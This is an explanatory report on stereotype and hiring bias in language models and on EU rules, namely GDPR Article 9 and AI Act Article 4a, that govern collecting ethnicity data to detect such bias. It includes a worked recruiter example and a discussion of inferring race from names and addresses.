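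It is also unclear what the right share of women is. The finished model made workers female more often than US labour statistics would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Gadhia and colleagues do not treat those statistics as a target. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) point out that a model which matched real population data would reproduce existing disparities. They propose leaving the model unchanged and correcting its output. For example, a user who needs invented applicant profiles could remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep differences that arise through education. The user has to decide which differences are justified, much as a court does when an employer pleads business necessity.

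### Stereotypes in stories

Leading models now do very well on older tests. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ. The right answer to many BBQ questions is that nobody can tell. In one example, a janitor and a scientist are talking, and the question is which of them failed classes at school. A model can learn to recognise such questions and still produce stereotypes in ordinary writing.

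To test this, Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI testing company Giskard, collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a high income, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The researchers recorded which other characteristics the model added. They kept an association if it was statistically significant and the added characteristic was at least twice as common as among all main characters. For example, if 2% of all main characters were Jewish, at least 4% of the rich ones had to be Jewish for the researchers to keep the association between being rich and being Jewish.

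The researchers found 1,580 associations and asked 247 people in the UK to rate how harmful each was. About 15% counted as harmful. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with jobs in finance, and ten linked high incomes with being Jewish. Larger and more capable models were no better. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

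The stereotypes also changed with the language. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, for instance, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A developer who cleaned or tested only English text could miss most of the stereotypes that users in other countries see. All the raters lived in the UK, though, so they may have misjudged stereotypes specific to India or Ukraine.

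### Do stereotypes predict hiring decisions?

If models simply acted on the associations in their training text, they would prefer white and male applicants for most well-paid jobs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job advertisements from large US companies. They wrote pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans, and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. They ran a similar test with male and female names on 13 of the models.

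| Model | White rate minus Black rate (percentage points) | Male rate minus female rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured white and male names. Its racial gap was slightly wider than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, and Claude 3 Haiku had the widest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women.

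Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had already found the same direction of bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). With simple prompts, the models they tested treated applicants almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove these gaps. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex while they were running reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points.

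Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal. The shift towards female characters in OLMo 3 fits this explanation. But they tested only finished models, only one of which dated from 2023, so they cannot rule out that other differences between the models caused the reversal.

The direction of a model's bias also depends on what it is asked to do. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. Some recommended about 89 cents for her for every dollar they recommended for him. An employer that used such a model for both decisions could discriminate against men in hiring and against women in pay.

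Other studies have found bias against Black applicants. Jiafu An and colleagues reported in 2025 that several models scored women higher than men but Black men lower than equally qualified white men. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job advertisement. Those models favoured CVs with names typical of white people in 85% of tests and CVs with female names in 11%.

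Less explicit cues about race may matter too. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models which described Black people favourably still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback had widened the gap between what the models wrote openly about race and how they responded to dialect. But Karvonen and Marks found that models could favour Black applicants as much when a college affiliation indicated their race as when a name did.

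The pronoun experiments support the claim that language models learn stereotyped associations from their training text. The hiring tests, however, contradict the general assumption that a model will then disadvantage the group that text disparages. A developer who relied on that assumption and added more text about successful women could widen a gap that already favours women. Rejecting men because of their sex is also unlawful, so an employer could be liable even when the bias runs against the usual stereotype.

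A vendor that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, like the one Punzi and colleagues describe, cannot change the pre-training text, but it can run a paired-name test. The test would need many CVs, because GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of the racial pairs. At that rate, 100 pairs would produce about six disagreements, too few to reveal a modest bias. The test also detects only differences that depend on the name. It would miss a penalty for career breaks, because the male and female versions of each CV would lose the same points.

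## Should developers collect sensitive data to find bias?

An employer has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity to find out whether its software rejects applicants of one ethnicity more often than others. Most employers do not know their applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts collecting this information because people can use it to discriminate. Since July 2026, the AI Act has let developers and users of AI process such data to look for bias, under six strict conditions. An employer can instead infer ethnicity from names and addresses, but this can hide much of a real gap in rejection rates or exaggerate it.

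### The ban in Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from collecting, storing or analysing special category data unless an exception applies. These categories are ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Disability data usually count as health data. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the list omits age, sex and marital status. The hiring firm can therefore compare men with women without an exception, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

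The ban exists because misuse of these data can do severe harm, such as discrimination at work or in public services, according to CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes an interpretation in which the GDPR protects people preventively, since an employer that never learns an applicant's religion cannot reject her for it.

That protection works better against a prejudiced manager than against a model, which can discriminate through proxies. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that an employer that wants to check its model for discrimination often does not know its applicants' ethnicity. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) gives the example of a system at the Dutch education agency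 that used age, type of education and distance, each of which looks neutral. To find out whether the three together reveal ethnicity, someone has to try to predict ethnicity from them, which requires data on ethnicity.

Two of the exceptions in Article 9 could allow developers to collect sensitive data. The first is explicit consent, but it must be freely given, and an applicant who wants a job may feel unable to refuse. The second allows processing for a substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it. Until the AI Act, EU law had no such provision for testing AI.

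### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Legislators created an exception for using sensitive data to find bias in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft required only "appropriate" safeguards, and Bekkum (2023) asked who would decide what was appropriate. The final 2024 text set six specific conditions. The exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, and only bias in the datasets they used for development. An employer that bought a hiring tool could not rely on it. Neither could Breeze, the dating app that had to stop its algorithm from discriminating, because dating apps are not on the Act's high-risk list.

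In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, in a text that the Council of the EU published. The changes before adoption mostly made it stricter:

| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Article 4a, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems and models | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary, and only for biases likely to endanger people, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination |
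| Does the exception oblige this second group to test? | Not covered | Unclear | No |

Much of the tightening followed the advice of the EU's data protection authorities in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension in principle, reasoning that using sensitive data to find bias creates risks for the people in the test, but that undetected bias may put many more people at risk once a system is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can include every harmful one.

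But they wanted the word "strictly" put back and the exception for other systems limited to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also asked for examples, and warned that the draft left it unclear whether other companies had a duty to test, because it said the rule "may apply" to them.

Legislators restored the strict necessity requirement for everyone and stated that the extension creates no duty to look for bias. Their example, in recital 9, is scoring tools for public permits and licences that could shut certain groups out of public services. They did not adopt the phrase "sufficiently serious", so a company has to judge for itself whether a likely harm to fundamental rights justifies collecting the data.

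### What "strictly necessary" means

The Act does not define the phrase, but the Court of Justice has interpreted necessity in other privacy cases. In *Schecke* (2010), it struck down EU rules on publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies, partly because legislators had not considered less intrusive ways to achieve the same aim. A company that wants to use Article 4a should therefore expect to explain why a smaller sample or a different kind of data would not work.

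Technical standards will not settle this soon. In June 2025, Davenport explained that the European working group on data was not standardising the exception because Article 10(5) was a conditional permission, not a requirement, there was little earlier work to build on, and the committee lacked the specific knowledge. He asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary", or the condition that other data "cannot" do the job effectively, and said help would be welcome. The data protection authorities and the Commission planned joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act for 2026, which could be a better place to answer these questions.

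### A recruiter's test for ethnic bias

Suppose a recruitment agency in Germany buys a CV-screening tool and uses it on 20,000 applicants a year. It suspects that the tool rejects too many people of Turkish origin, who make up 5% of its applicants. The agency is a deployer, so it could not have used Article 10(5), but it can use Article 4a. Osborne Clarke reproduces the six conditions:

| Condition | What the agency would have to do |
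|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Show that it considered tests without applicants' ethnicity, and why they fall short |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Store the answers under random codes, apart from names and CVs |
| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people only | Let two analysts under a duty of confidentiality see the answers, and no recruiters |
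| (d) No transfer to, or access by, other parties | Keep the answers from the tool's vendor and from its own clients |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before it starts |
| (f) Written reasons | Record why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked |

Condition (a) probably requires the agency to begin with a paired-name test, using Turkish and German names, because the test does not involve any real person's ethnicity. If the tool scores the German names higher, the agency has found a bias and may not need to collect anything. If the tool scores the names equally, it could still be giving lower scores for Turkish degrees or certain postal codes, and the agency would need real applicants' results to find out.

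The agency could check for bias by asking only a sample of the 20,000 applicants about their ethnicity. Suppose the tool accepts 35% of applicants of Turkish origin and 50% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a conventional significance test, the agency needs about 170 people from each group. A random sample has to include about 3,400 applicants, a sixth of the total, to contain 170 of Turkish origin. The agency would therefore have to ask more than 3,000 other people about their ethnicity, and even more if applicants of Turkish origin made up a smaller share of the total.

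Condition (d) creates a practical problem because the agency can find the bias, but only the vendor can retrain the tool. The agency may tell the vendor that the acceptance rates are 50% and 35%, since those figures identify nobody, but it may not share individual records. If the vendor needs such records to correct the model, it has to collect its own. Under condition (e), if the vendor releases a new version after the agency has deleted its data, the agency must ask new applicants for their data to test it.

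A developer that meets all six conditions also needs a lawful basis under the GDPR, as it would for any use of personal data. A provider of a high-risk system can rely on its legal duty to examine its datasets for bias. The agency has no such duty, so it would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which gives applicants a right to object. If people of Turkish origin object more often than others, the sample will no longer be representative.

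*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a similar recruitment case and concludes that correcting an ethnic bias can be lawful if the company meets the conditions and its other GDPR duties. If the company used the data for another purpose, it would break both laws. The agency could not, for instance, use the answers to decide who sees its job advertisements.

Cautious lawyers may advise the agency not to test for bias. Mishandling special category data can lead to a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the AI Act imposes no penalty on a deployer for failing to look for ethnic bias. If the agency finds a bias and does not correct it, it also creates evidence against itself. Equality law is the main reason to test, since a court may ask the agency to justify its results whether or not it has measured them.

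### Volunteers, outside bodies and synthetic people

Asking for volunteers is the least intrusive way to collect real data, but few people may answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey. At that rate, the agency would get 1,200 answers a year, about 60 of them from people of Turkish origin. The people who answer may also differ from those who do not, which LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for statistically. They could recover the direction of a bias but had trouble estimating its size, and they would have had to repeat the correction for every AI system they tested.

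The agency could also use a trusted third party that already holds the information, such as a national statistics office. The agency would send the office a list of applicants and their results, and the office would match them with its own records and return only totals for each group. Condition (d) arguably allows this, because the ethnicity records never leave the office. The office would still need legal authority to match the records. Paying an outside auditor to analyse ethnicity data that the agency has collected is riskier, because the auditor might count as one of the "other parties", a term the Act does not define.

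Encryption may offer a way round the problem. Punzi and colleagues draw attention to recital 69, in which legislators mention technology that brings algorithms to the data, so that nobody has to copy or transmit the raw data. LinkedIn has built something similar for testing. One team holds estimates of members' ethnicity, and another holds the scores and outcomes from the AI system. The test then runs in three steps:

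1. Both teams encrypt the members' identity numbers with their own keys. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match their records without reading each other's lists.
2. The first team multiplies the other team's encrypted results by the ethnicity estimates and adds them up, without being able to read them.
3. The second team decrypts only the totals, and the company deletes all the data on individuals.

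LinkedIn also randomly changes some of the volunteers' answers before using them. With six ethnic categories, the chance of keeping the true answer is e^ε / (e^ε + 5), where ε is a privacy setting. If ε is 2, the system keeps about 60% of answers and changes the rest, so nobody can be sure what a particular member said. Because the analysts know how often answers change, they can still estimate the total for each category.

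LinkedIn uses this system to test its ranking algorithms, which shows the method works on a large scale. Both teams belong to the same company, so condition (d) might not be an obstacle in Europe. It could be an obstacle for the comparable systems at Airbnb and Meta, which involve outside organisations. Encryption protects the ethnicity estimates but does not make them more accurate.

A developer could generate synthetic data, such as artificial applicants with realistic combinations of ethnicity, education and address, but to make them realistic it needs a sample of real people whose ethnicity it knows. The developer may therefore need to rely on Article 4a to produce the synthetic data, even if others could then use those data without relying on it. Bekkum also notes that the more closely synthetic records resemble real ones, the less privacy they offer.

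### Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses

American companies and regulators often infer race, because US law generally forbids lenders to ask about it except for mortgages. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group, given surname and area) = P(group, given surname) × P(area, given group) / the sum of the same product for all groups

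Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. A woman with that surname lives in a suburb that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and suburb figures gives 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for Black and 0.4 × 0.0004 = 0.00016 for white, so the probability that she is Black is 0.00006 / (0.00006 + 0.00016), or 27%. An analyst who picks the more likely group will classify her as white, which is wrong if she is Black.

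BISG was wrong about 15.1% of people in Florida's voter records, according to *STRATA* (2025), and it often misclassified members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. An accuracy of 85% sounds adequate, but it can badly distort a measurement of bias. Suppose an employer has 800 white and 200 Black applicants, and the method labels 70 of the white applicants as Black and 80 of the Black applicants as white:

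| | White selection rate | Black selection rate | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 400/800 = 50% | 70/200 = 35% | 15 | 0.70 |
| Inferred race, if errors are unrelated to selection | 393/810 = 48.5% | 77/190 = 40.5% | 8 | 0.84 |
| Inferred race, if the Black applicants labelled white are the more successful ones | 413/810 = 51% | 57/190 = 30% | 21 | 0.59 |

In the second row, each inferred group mixes people from both real groups, so the inferred groups' selection rates are closer together. The gap shrinks by almost half, and an employer that fails the four-fifths test appears to pass it. In the third row, the tool selects 60% of the Black applicants whom the method mistakes for white, perhaps because they live in richer areas and went to better schools. The applicants still labeled Black are selected less often, so the method exaggerates the gap.

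Researchers have found that using inferred race can understate or overstate disparities in real data. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small-business loans in which inferring race with BISG produced an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from photographs, which are also an imperfect benchmark. Two studies of mortgages found that inferred race produced larger disparities than borrowers' self-reported race.

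Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain why a more accurate method of inferring race may not solve the problem. They linked self-reported race in North Carolina's voter records to car insurance prices by postal area. Errors in the inferred race depended on an area's racial mix and wealth, and remained related to prices even after statistical controls, so the estimated disparities could be too small or too large. They warn regulators against simply substituting inferred race for self-reported race, an approach that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered.

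A correction called BIRDiE can remove the distortion under certain assumptions, including that a person's name is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. That may be reasonable for a tax audit, but not for hiring if the name itself influences recruiters or models. Black applicants with distinctively Black names might then do worse than other Black applicants, so the correction could fail in the cases an employer most needs to find.

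European employers face a further obstacle because few countries publish census tables of surnames by ethnicity. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes a version of the method that needs only lists of names from each group. It performed as well as the standard method in Florida and North Carolina, and the researchers also used it to predict religious sect in Lebanon. But Article 9 still applies to inferred data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that reveals someone's sexual orientation by deduction is special category data, and the same reasoning would cover an ethnicity deduced from a name. The agency would still need an exception, and it would be labelling people without asking them.

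### Who should bear the risk?

Supporters of collecting sensitive data argue that not having it mostly protects the organisation. Without the data, a company can't find or correct much of the discrimination its system causes, as IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* explains, and rejected applicants can't prove it. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that misuse would most harm the people the measurement is meant to protect, but argue that important biases would stay hidden without any measurement.

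Opponents reply that a company can abuse the exception or lose the data to hackers, and that simply storing the data can stigmatise people. Collection may also deter some people from applying, which Bekkum calls a "chilling effect". The benefit is uncertain too, because a company that measures a bias may not know how to remove it. Amsterdam, for example, carefully measured the bias in its welfare model but failed to correct it.

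Some groups have particular reason to fear registers. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, officials used registration records to find and deport Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews were killed. In Rwanda in 1994, killers at roadblocks picked out Tutsi by the ethnicity on their identity cards. In 2013, the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept a register of more than 4,000 Roma, including children. The Dutch tax authority was able to search for every Ghanaian benefit applicant only because it had everyone's nationality on file. In each case, when officials recorded the information, people had no way of knowing who would later use it.

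These examples are a strong argument against permanent, complete records of ethnicity. They are a weaker argument against coded data on a sample of 3,400 people that a recruiter deletes after one test, because a later government or a thief would find little to use. The six conditions favour this temporary, coded collection, though a paired-name test or totals from a statistics office would often be safer still. But an applicant who receives the agency's questionnaire cannot check whether the agency deletes her answer. She has to trust the agency or the data protection authorities, which, according to the joint opinion, are primarily responsible for supervising the use of Article 4a.
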